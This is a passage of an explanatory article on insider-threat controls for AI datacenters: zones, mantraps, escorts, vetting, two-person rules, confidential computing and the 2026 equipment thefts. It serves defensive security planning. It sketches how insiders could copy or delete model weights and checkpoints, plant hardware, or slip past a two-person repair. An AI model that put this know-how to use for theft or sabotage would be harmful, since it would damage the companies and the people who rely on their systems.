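# Insider-Threat Controls in AI Datacenters: Access, Two-Person Rules, Data-Device Bans and Data Destruction

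## What an insider in an AI datacenter can reach

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Over the years, thousands of people may have legitimate business on such a site, and some of them could copy its most valuable files or stop its machines without breaking in. *People risks for owners*, guidance for datacenter operators from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. This includes contractors, suppliers and customers as well as employees. It also includes people who become a threat only after years in the job, or after leaving it.

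Most controls against insiders predate AI. They include locked doors, escorts, a second person's approval, exit searches and shredders for old disks. How well they work depends on what each person on site can access.

### The site and its networks

The servers are kept in racks in rooms called data halls. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes a server as roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. The expensive parts in an AI hall are the accelerators, which are GPUs and similar chips that do the calculations. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes one common rack, Nvidia's NVL72, as a little over two meters tall, with 72 GPUs and a power draw of more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary rack draws about a tenth of that.

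Air cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Power comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. If these sources fail, batteries supply power for the few minutes until diesel generators start. Plans for one site in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 of these generators.

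*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, and the storage zone holds the data. An access zone connects both to the outside world, and a management zone lets administrators configure and monitor everything else. The management network reaches a small controller on each server's motherboard, which works independently of the operating system. An administrator can use this controller to cut the power, install firmware or change how the server starts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of this management layer can cascade across a whole cluster. An insider with the right password for it can therefore do more damage remotely than someone physically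 attacking equipment in the data hall.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a small working cluster with 63 servers and 504 GPUs. Its computing, storage and management traffic runs over three physically separate networks. All the servers share one two-pebibyte storage system, which holds the checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training state, from which training resumes after a failure.

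### Who holds a badge

The operator's own staff may be a minority of the people on site. NPSA describes a typical datacenter as having relatively few of them, alongside several other groups:

- Guards, cleaners and maintenance workers, most of whom work for contractors.
- Engineers from the companies whose servers stand in the building. Under colocation, one company owns the building with its power and cooling, and another owns the servers.

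An AI site adds vendor engineers, who repair the servers, storage and cooling equipment that their employers sold. Construction crews may still be working on the next building. Epoch AI counts around 3,000 workers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. The AI company's own researchers and administrators are insiders too, though many of them log in from elsewhere and never visit the building.

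Even in a small installation, the divisions between employers can be confusing. Five organizations, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean arm, shared the monitoring of the cluster that Lablup describes. Each has its own hiring practices, and weak practices at any one can affect the other four.

NPSA gives several reasons for extra care with contractors. Managers often hire them in a hurry, so they feel pressure to skip checks on someone who will be there only briefly. Contractors' income can be irregular, which makes a bribe more tempting. Their first loyalty may be to another firm. Some also stay for years on repeatedly renewed short contracts, with little or no new screening.

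### Two kinds of harm

An AI company loses confidentiality when somebody copies its weights, checkpoints or research code. It loses availability when somebody damages machines, data or power, so that training stops or customers get no service. An outage in a data hall is obvious, but copying leaves the original file in place, so the company may never learn that it happened and cannot recall the copy if it does.

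Security engineers usually add a third goal, integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, lists all three as objectives. But secret changes to a model happen mostly in data and code, and a building's conventional controls mainly protect the other two goals.

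Weights matter so much because they are the product of everything that went into the model. The US research organization RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that reproducing a model without its weights requires the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run the model.

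Model weights are small enough to carry. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model at Meta with two trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, its weights take up four terabytes, which fits on a single modern server drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes the training state.

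Research code is harder to protect because many more people need to see it and it takes up little space. An engineer can also memorize a model's architecture, as RAND notes, and a search at the exit can't detect that.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes checkpoints as both the recovery mechanism for a long training run and a portable copy of the model. Keeping more of them reduces the damage from an accident but gives a thief more copies to steal.

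### A technician, a storage administrator and a guard

A rack technician opens servers and replaces drives, accelerators, network cards and cables. Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes, but the local solid-state drives in many servers keep theirs. Unencrypted model weights written to such a drive may still be readable after the drive has failed and been removed. One drive may hold only a fraction of a model, since training software spreads the weights over many machines. The technician can also plant hardware. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

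An insider can interrupt a conventional training job by pulling one cable, because all the accelerators work in step. The job then restarts from the last checkpoint, which Salpekar and colleagues measured as taking up to ten minutes on 100,000 GPUs. A single interruption is therefore a nuisance, but a campaign of them, or a coolant leak over several racks, would do much more damage.

A storage administrator may never enter the hall, but can probably do the most harm of the three. The storage in Lablup's example could deliver up to 700 gigabytes per second, so reading a four-terabyte file at full speed takes about six seconds. Moving the file out of the building is slower, and depends on the bandwidth of the outgoing connections and whether anyone is monitoring them. The same account can usually delete files too. Lablup recorded 406 bursts of checkpoint saving in 55 days, more than seven a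 day. An administrator who deleted all the checkpoints, along with any backups under the same account, would force the training run to start over.

A guard normally has no account on any of these systems, but does have keys, a post at the door, and access to the camera feeds and visitor log, often when hardly anyone else is around. A corrupt guard is useful to a thief mainly for letting other people do things, such as enter under a false name or leave with an unrecorded disk. Guards can also do damage themselves, because their rounds may take them past the generators and chillers. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on power and cooling among the ways to deny service.

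### Why parts and people keep moving

An AI datacenter concentrates more of its value in a few files than an ordinary datacenter does, and its hardware breaks more often. Guo and Tomlinson write that failures in these dense installations occur daily, sometimes hourly.

*MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, cites an estimate for the links between network cards and switches. If each link fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them will have its first failure in less than half an hour.

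Salpekar and colleagues report that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. Accelerator memory was the largest single cause, with 155 of the 678 interruptions in their table. Solid-state drives accounted for 30, and a firmware bug in such drives contributed to the 122 listed under devices on the servers' internal connections. Drive failures matter here out of proportion to their number, because a failed drive may still contain data when somebody removes it.

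For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the same team puts the rate at one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. The smaller job's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day would give only about 29 a day at that size, assuming eight GPUs per server. Either large clusters fail more often per machine, or the two figures count different events. The cluster in Lablup's report, which had only 504 GPUs but newer ones, had 17 failures in 55 days.

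Not every failure requires a technician at the rack. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery from such faults, reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73 percent. This range is so wide that interruption counts are a poor guide to the number of repair visits. Even at the higher share, 80 failures a day would leave about 22 that need more than a restart. A remote reset would fix some of those, and a technician would have to go to the rack for the rest.

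The person who repairs hardware in an AI datacenter often works for the manufacturer. IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent per month in its AI clusters, and the vendor had to repair many of the failures, according to the summary in *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovery from hardware faults.

All this traffic makes an insider harder to notice. Staff are used to seeing unfamiliar engineers with carts of server parts in the data hall, and they can mistake a deliberate fault for one of the day's genuine ones.

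Construction adds to the number of people on site, because operators open the first buildings of a campus while crews are still working on the next. Epoch AI says that with thousands of construction workers from several organizations, vetting everyone is hard. It puts the building time for Abilene at about two years, while xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days. Sites are also getting larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single AI datacenter has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

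In a survey that AFCOM, an association of datacenter professionals, discussed in 2026, 61 percent of respondents ranked human threats among their top concerns, compared with 58 percent for ransomware. Human threats included outsiders as well as insiders, so the figure is weak evidence about insiders. About 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the previous one to two years, and stricter vetting of vendors and contractors was among the most common changes.

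### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

A malicious insider does harm deliberately, motivated by money, resentment or conviction. Some take the job for that purpose. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes "candidate placement", in which an outside organization gets its own person hired.

A coerced insider acts under pressure, such as extortion, which RAND lists alongside bribery. A background check covers a person's past, so it may well expose a planted candidate with a false employment history, but it cannot reveal that somebody will threaten an honest technician's family three years later.

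Careless insiders intend no harm. They hold a door for a stranger, plug in a phone to charge it, or wipe the wrong storage volume. NPSA's definition excludes them because it covers only people who exploit their access or intend to. Guo and Tomlinson include them, describing insiders who may "steal, sabotage, or unintentionally expose" models and training data. The broader definition is more useful for designing controls, because an outsider who follows a polite employee through a door gets the same access as one who bribed that employee, and an accidental deletion destroys a checkpoint as thoroughly as a deliberate one. The NIST and SL5 Task Force drafts also count AI agents as possible insiders, but the controls described here are for people.

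### Security levels and the catalogue of controls

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND identified 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, based on how strong an attacker a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
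| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's security levels first account for insiders at SL3. An SL2 site has guards, restricted visitor access and a log of who came in, but the threat model for that level excludes insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. RAND placed employees at SL3 with criminal hackers partly for convenience, because a solid defense against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The levels are based on the resources behind an operation, so a technician who works for a foreign intelligence service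 belongs under SL4 or SL5.

The levels are a limited guide to insider-threat controls because they cover only theft. RAND expressly excluded availability, so a site could reach a high level and still be easy to sabotage. The levels are also based on interviews with about 30 experts rather than on measured results. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and generally saw insiders as a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about the higher levels, especially about measures that slow down research. Some thought weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

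Most organizations with high security needs start from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems. It sorts the controls into families with short codes, such as AC for access control, PE for physical and environmental protection and PS for personnel security. Each control has a number, and a second number in parentheses marks an enhancement. For example, PE-2(3) restricts who may enter a facility without an escort, AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve certain commands, and PM-12 calls for an insider threat program.

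Many entries contain blanks. AC-3(2), for example, leaves each organization to decide which commands need two approvals, so two datacenters can apply the same control and be protected to very different degrees. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay, a document that fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for one kind of site. For AC-3(2), it emphasizes operations that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For PE-2(3), it allows only people with the highest of its five clearance grades into the protected zones without an escort, and requires two of them to be present at all times.

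## Controlling who gets in: zones, mantraps, escorts and vetting

Operators limit what an insider can physically reach by putting a series of barriers between the road and the server racks, and letting fewer people through each successive one. *Data Center Security Principles*, a 2026 guide from the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, calls this defense in depth. The layers overlap, so one broken lock or careless guard does not give access to the whole site.

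### From the gate to the rack

Suppose a server manufacturer sends a technician to replace a failed accelerator. The visit varies by site but usually goes like this.

At the outer gate, a guard checks the technician's name and vehicle against a list of expected visitors and records the name, license plate and time. This turns away people with no business on the site, but it doesn't stop a thief whose employer has booked the visit.

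In the lobby, another guard checks the technician's face against an identity document and the work order against the day's schedule. The technician gets a temporary badge that opens only the doors on the way to the job and expires at the end of the shift. The log links the technician to a badge number and a host responsible for the visit. The guard will catch someone using a colleague's appointment if he or she checks carefully.

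The next barrier is the mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors. The inner door opens only after the outer one has closed and the system has verified the one person inside. The technician presents the badge and a second proof of identity, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, and the system records the attempt whether or not it succeeds. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist of ordinary measures for AI systems, recommends requiring a second proof of identity at the entrances to critical areas because badges can be cloned.

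Cameras cover the aisles of the data hall. The last barrier is the rack door or, in a colocation building, a cage, which is a mesh enclosure around one customer's racks. An electronic lock can open for one badge during the hours of one work order and record when the door opened and closed. With ordinary keys, a guard notes on a sheet who took which key. Either way, a technician sent to repair one rack cannot open the next one, but can still misuse the rack under repair.

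Inner barriers matter most against insiders, because a perimeter fence doesn't stop a technician who is authorized to enter. For attacks by force, NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) recommends deterring, detecting and delaying the attackers so that guards have time to respond. Delay matters less against spies, who try to go unnoticed, and for them NPSA recommends putting barriers, access control and detection as close to the asset as possible. It adds that this can also reduce the risk from insiders.

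NPSA also recommends securing openings other than doors, with grilles on any duct large enough for a person and mesh on smaller ones through which somebody could pass material out of a secure area. It counts the meet-me room, where outside telecommunications networks connect to those in the building, as part of a customer's boundary. The customer does not control this room, but its cables lead directly to the customer's racks.

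### Tailgating, shared badges and biometrics

Tailgating means following an authorized person through a door, often because that person is being polite. At an ordinary door, one badge can let in three people while the log records only one name. When someone lends a badge to a colleague, the log records the badge's owner instead of the person who entered. Both habits let in people who should not be there and make the log less reliable for investigators after a theft.

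Mantraps are meant to stop tailgating, and biometric checks are meant to stop people from using borrowed badges. When a new employee enrolls, the operator scans a fingerprint, an iris or a face and stores a mathematical summary of it. At the door, a reader makes a new scan and calculates how similar the two are. No two scans of the same finger are identical, so the operator has to set a threshold for a match. A stricter threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more real staff. The Security Industry Association's guide recommends no more friction than the risk justifies. Limiting friction also helps security here, because people will start holding the door for each other if a reader keeps rejecting them.

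Biometric checks depend on accurate enrollment. If a corrupt clerk enrolls a stranger under an employee's name, every later scan will confirm the false identity. The law can also limit these checks. Thiergart and colleagues list an Illinois law on biometric data among the obstacles that might restrict staff monitoring.

Entry logs vary in quality. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-3 Physical Access Control*, which reproduces NIST's guidance, allows a written log, an automated one or a mixture. A dishonest guard can leave a name out of a written log more easily than out of an automated one. RAND's checklist recommends keeping camera footage and entry logs for 90 days. That is long enough to investigate a missing server, but the victim of a copied model may not discover the theft within 90 days, if ever.

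Zones and mantraps don't stop an authorized person who enters alone under their own name and intends harm. Operators rely on escorts, two-person presence and vetting to guard against this.

### The strictest published design

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains the most demanding public design for an AI site. It borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for the secure rooms in which intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to the protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no such path but may be in the same building.

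The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an enclosure with no gaps, even where pipes, cables and air ducts pass through. The enclosure blocks sound and radio signals. The draft prohibits windows unless safety codes require them, and any such windows must not open. It calls for mantraps at every entry and exit, with multi-factor authentication and sensors to detect tailgating.

Intrusion sensors cover the entry points, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or within 15 if it is kept in approved security containers when the room is empty. Server racks are not approved containers, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall. On a large campus, this probably means keeping a response team on site. The sensors are mainly useful against intruders. They help less against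 insiders because a hall with dozens of hardware failures a day is seldom empty, and a motion detector cannot distinguish a repair from tampering.

The draft requires an escort for anyone inside the zone who lacks its top clearance, even if they are only one grade lower. The escort must have the top clearance and stay with the visitor at all times, and the operator must log everything the visitor does. The basic idea is conventional. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, describes clearances for sensitive areas and records of escorted visits as standard practice, and its rules for top secret areas allow only people with clearance to enter without an escort.

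Escorting takes a lot of staff time in an AI datacenter because repairs are so frequent. If a large cluster needs 20 repair visits a day and each takes an hour, escorts will spend 20 hours a day supervising them. Escorts also have to understand what they see, because someone who cannot tell a network card from a storage drive cannot verify what a technician is doing. The draft reserves its top clearance for custodians of the model weights, so an operator must either use these people as escorts or give the clearance to many more employees. Clearing more employees would let more people enter without an escort, although the draft's two-person requirement would still apply to them.

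The rule affects offices even more. The draft allows researchers to work on the protected network from a distant office, but that office must also be a Red Zone. Read literally, the rule requires every researcher there to have either the top clearance or a permanent escort. The drafters may not intend that, and a later working version of the vetting rules refers to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, the smaller areas that hold the systems with direct access to the weights.

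Thiergart and colleagues say that ICD 705 may need an update and additions for AI datacenters. They have not settled whether the systems that hold weights need their own rack, room or building. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify the zone, and the drafters ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

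Ordinary sites do much less. RAND's checklist calls for badge and biometric systems, guards, cameras and entry logs. Large cloud operators publicly describe broadly similar measures, along with time-limited access and escorts for visitors. These descriptions rarely include the figures needed for a proper comparison, such as alarm response times. NPSA advises operators bidding for a contract to give customers security details under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders are unlikely to find them.

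In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels. If it is right, most of them have only just reached the level at which RAND first takes insiders into account.

### Vetting and its limits

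Vetting is supposed to keep dangerous people from getting a badge. The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what its holder can access. SenL-1 is for staff with basic corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of model weights. The company reviews the levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly.

| Level | Screening | Main obligations |
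|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Private disclosure form | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Private disclosure form | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and references | Also gives notice of travel; acknowledges dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus verified interviews with the person and references | Also follows special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

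US federal regulations set only three sensitivity levels for national security positions (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). The SL5 scale has to cover everyone in a company, including people whose work is not sensitive.

The disclosure form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, which asks about such things as past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and criminal records. The draft calls its version a "Private SF-86" because the company can check answers only against sources lawfully open to private employers, which exclude intelligence files. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, but an applicant who lies on a company's form may lose only the job.

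Rescreening takes place every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from continuous monitoring triggers an extra check. These checks may reveal new debts or a recent arrest, but someone a foreign service recruits soon after one screening could work for about a year before the next.

Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and say that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to reach adequate security against the most capable states. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens and staff in other countries to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap for AI companies because they recruit internationally.

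The SL5 Task Force's later *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, from a working version of the standard that the group updated in June 2026, gives the government a larger role. It sets out two paths. One is a formal partnership in which government agencies investigate people and decide on their clearance. The task force says this gives the strongest assurance but may depend on new legal authority. The other is the private five-level system, which companies can adopt on their own. The task force calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research.

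Other specialists have also asked for government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would include personnel and facility security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Its agenda for cooperation between government and AI companies includes vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. However, vetting is not among the ten priorities that participants scored highest.

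No published study measures how many malicious insiders such vetting would catch at an AI company. An intelligence service can get around checks on a candidate's history by recruiting someone with a clean past.

### Contractors, builders and people who leave

Contractors are harder to vet because another company hires them. Two or three contracts may separate the datacenter's operator from the person who cleans its floors, and a screening requirement works only if every contract in between includes it. The SL5 draft therefore tells companies to pass their supply-chain security requirements down to subcontractors. A vendor might also send any of hundreds of technicians, and the operator cannot interview them all in advance. The practical substitute is to escort them, so the quality of escorting matters a great deal at an AI site.

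Construction crews are too numerous to escort, so operators usually separate them from the working buildings with a complete fence, their own gate and badges that open no doors on the other side. This becomes difficult when the new building must connect to the power, cooling and networks of the old one. NPSA warns that mistakes during design and construction can weaken a datacenter's security after it opens. It recommends sharing sensitive drawings only with people who need them and keeping sensitive details out of public planning documents. The operator should also replace the builders' locks and cancel their badges before the first servers arrive.

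When the personnel office closes a departing employee's file, that should immediately cancel the person's badge, biometric record and every computer account. Someone also has to collect keys and change any door codes or passwords the person shared with colleagues. Delays are dangerous because a person who has just lost a job may have a grievance and a badge that still works. The SL5 draft also provides for suspending access when warning signs appear, before anyone has decided whether to dismiss the person.

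A contractor's technician can resign on Friday and still have a valid datacenter badge on Monday if the contractor forgets to tell the operator. Short expiry dates help because the badge then stops working without anyone having to act. Operators can also regularly compare their badge lists with each contractor's list of current staff.

### The equipment thefts of 2026

A wave of thefts in 2026 showed how much criminals want AI hardware. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes an NBC investigation that identified about two dozen cargo thefts since the previous year. In it, industry leaders and investigators put losses of equipment in transit at over $100 million since June.

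A driver rammed an unmarked police car that was escorting a trailer to a datacenter campus in Georgia. The trailer turned up a few days later, missing $13 million worth of equipment. A server rack worth $10 million disappeared on the way to Texas after a similar collision, and someone had manipulated its GPS tracker. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves also use phishing and hacked accounts, and describes a single $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada.

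*Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Overhaul, a supply-chain risk management company, has recorded more than $150 million in AI cargo losses since it began tracking them. The number of such thefts has risen 34 percent since 2024, and the value of the stolen goods has more than doubled. Overhaul's total covers a longer period than NBC's, and adding the two would probably count some thefts twice.

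None of the thefts in these reports took place inside a working datacenter. Some happened at warehouses, including the theft of more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips in California in December 2024, a day before delivery. The closest case to a data hall was at a construction site in Loudoun County, where thieves took about $100,000 worth of wire in July, according to *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026).

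The role of insiders is unclear, because none of these reports identifies an employee or contractor as the source of a thief's information. Some of the thieves did know a lot, however. *Thieves Make Off With $11.4 Million in NVIDIA Hardware* (Bild, 2026) described how a truck bearing the logo the shipper expected collected six pallets in Oakland, California, and then vanished. That kind of detail could have come from someone at the shipper or the freight company, or from a hacked email account. The authorities had not disclosed how the thieves got control of the load.

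Evidence of insider theft is clearer when equipment is disposed of. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, covered a criminal case involving the records and disposal company Iron Mountain, over devices stolen during an equipment-disposal job. The company called it an isolated historical incident.

The absence of reported thefts from data halls is weak evidence that the doors and guards work, because trucks are easier targets and operators have little reason to publicize a theft on their own premises. The 2026 thefts also differ from espionage, since a new accelerator has a high resale value but contains no model weights. Losing one costs money and delays construction but does not expose a model.

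### What confidential computing takes away from a person at the rack

Encryption can make access to a server less valuable. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit over a network, but a model cannot run while its weights are encrypted this way. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, published by Anthropic, explains that the calculations need direct access to the values of the weights. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere in the machine.

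Confidential computing makes that place as small as possible. It keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware, including in memory that the rest of the server could otherwise read. In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI accelerators, the process has four steps:

1. The weights arrive at the server encrypted, and the server's own operating system has no key.
2. The accelerator produces a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, using a secret built into the chip. This is called attestation.
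3. A separate system checks the statement and releases the key only if the accelerator is genuine and its firmware is authorized.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights internally, does the calculations, and encrypts any data again before the rest of the server can reach it.

If this works, an administrator with full control of the server's operating system still cannot read the weights, and a technician who removes a drive gets only encrypted data. But the people who approve the software and control the release of keys keep their power, and a technician can still switch the machine off. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone might extract data by combining several individually approved operations, and that current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

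Commercial products also fall short of the four steps. According to the SL5 draft, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on protections in the server's main processor. The draft calls for the accelerator to control these functions itself. More important for physical security, the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks. Manufacturers promise protection against hostile software but assume that nobody with the skill, tools and time to tamper with the hardware will get near it, which depends on locked racks and attentive escorts.

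The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security measures, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the data is unencrypted. Manufacturers need years to design such features into a chip and must do so before production, so operators cannot add them to accelerators they have already installed.

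## Two-person rules

Mantraps and vetting limit who reaches a server, and encryption limits what they can read there. Some people still need access they could misuse. A two-person rule forces them to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague before they can do serious harm.

Two-person rules take two forms. Two-person presence requires two authorized people to be together in an area, each able to see what the other does. With dual authorization, a system carries out a command only after two authorized people approve it, and they can be in different cities.

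Two-person presence guards against physical acts, such as pocketing a drive or cutting a coolant hose, that dual authorization can't stop because no computer has to approve them. Dual authorization can block a storage administrator from copying weights from home, which two-person presence does nothing to prevent.

A colleague in the data hall watches the whole job and can interrupt it. An approver usually sees only a request and has to trust the requester to do what it describes.

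NIST treats "dual authorization" and "two-person control" as synonyms, and banks call similar arrangements "segregation of duties", so a company that reports having two-person control may have only one of the two forms.

### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

The two-person rule, familiar from films in which two officers turn their keys to launch a missile, is at least a century older than such missiles. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history from the US Sandia National Laboratories, describes a shipment of gold from London to Paris in 1855. The railway company used safes with two locks. During the train journey, it kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone so that nobody on board could open the safes. An employee gave thieves a wax impression of one key, and they copied the other, which was in an unlocked cupboard. By 1914, American safe-deposit companies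 had boxes that opened only when the customer and the company acted together.

A stricter version of the two-person rule was developed for nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy issued a memorandum on coded locks for American weapons deployed with NATO forces. His science adviser's list of the locks' purposes began with protection against a single deranged person. With some locks, one person set half of the code and a second person set the other half.

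The nuclear rules also require each person to understand the other's work. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) calls for at least two authorized people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, both able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. Pedersen found no such requirement in a 1979 report for the Navy and considers the requirement a major development because it is no longer enough for the second person to merely watch.

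The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out who can form a pair. Both members must be trained in nuclear safety, assigned to the task, and certified under a program that assesses their reliability. They must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot an incorrect act promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a pair, nor can a person inside an area and the person controlling its entrance.

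The Air Force calls an area under this rule a no-lone zone. A violation occurs when one person there has the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happens. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if the colleague could not have done any harm in that time. This definition is practical for a datacenter too, because investigators can more easily establish that somebody was alone with an open server than prove what that person did.

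The nuclear standard's competence requirement is harder for datacenters to copy. A datacenter can post a guard beside every technician fairly cheaply, but a guard will not notice that the technician has removed the wrong drive or installed an altered network card, so the second person would have to be another technician.

### The NSA after Snowden

The best-documented attempt to apply the rule to computer rooms began at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor and system administrator in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. He gave many of them to journalists.

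Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). A growing number were contractors. Alexander announced a two-person rule. Sampson compared it to one the military had adopted after the WikiLeaks disclosures (*This is how the NSA plans to stop the next PRISM leak*).

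News reports described the NSA's two-person rule differently. According to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013), two administrators would have to work simultaneously to reach key information. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) described a system in which one employee needs another's approval. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that the agency was considering requiring two people of comparable authority and experience. Comparable authority matters because a junior employee may hesitate to challenge a boss.

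The NSA made slow progress. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, according to LinuxSecurity's *In an effort to lock the barn door after the horse has escaped*. In August 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms. Auditors visited four sites and saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of them, including the large data center in Utah. If the racks are unlocked, two people who enter a room to repair one server can open all the others. The agency also lacked guidance on managing keys and had not reduced the number of people with privileged access.

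In 2018, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not properly implemented the two-person rule, Nextgov reported. Defense One (2019) described the same failing. The audits checked whether the agency followed the rule, so they provide little evidence of how many thefts it would prevent. But the NSA had still not implemented the rule properly after six years, despite having money, vetted staff and a very strong motive. An AI company that announces the same rule for dozens of buildings should expect a similar gap between policy and practice.

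### Replacing a drive with two people present

Suppose a solid-state drive fails in a server that holds part of a model. No company has published its full procedure for such a repair, but a strict one, borrowing from the nuclear rules, could go like this:

1. The scheduling system creates a work order for one server and one drive. It picks two qualified technicians at random from those on shift and tells them only when the job is about to start.
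2. Both technicians go through the mantrap, one at a time. The rack's lock opens only after it has read both badges.
3. One technician finds the failed drive. The other reads the serial number from the drive and compares it with the work order, without first hearing the answer from the colleague.
4. One technician swaps the drives while the other watches and checks that nothing else has changed inside the server.
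5. Both sign for the old drive, put it in a numbered container and seal it. They stay together until they have handed it over for destruction.
6. Both check that the rack is locked, and the system records the time.

The procedure is most likely to fail at step 4, if the new drive doesn't fit or a cable is missing and one technician leaves to get a replacement. The other is then alone with an open server, which the Air Force would treat as a violation. The technicians can avoid this by closing the rack and leaving together, but that is tedious late in a night shift, and many pairs will probably not do it unless somebody checks the camera footage.

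Seals provide some evidence of tampering afterward. The Air Force lets only two-person teams install them, and it bars the people who store and count the unused seals from installing them. Otherwise, a dishonest technician could break a seal and replace it with a spare.

Under the Air Force's rules, a repair in a no-lone zone by an unqualified technician from the manufacturer takes three people instead of two, because the technician may enter only with a qualified pair as escort. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues seems to have the same effect in its Red Zones, where both members of a pair need the top clearance and a vendor's technician would not normally have it.

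### Exporting weights with two approvals

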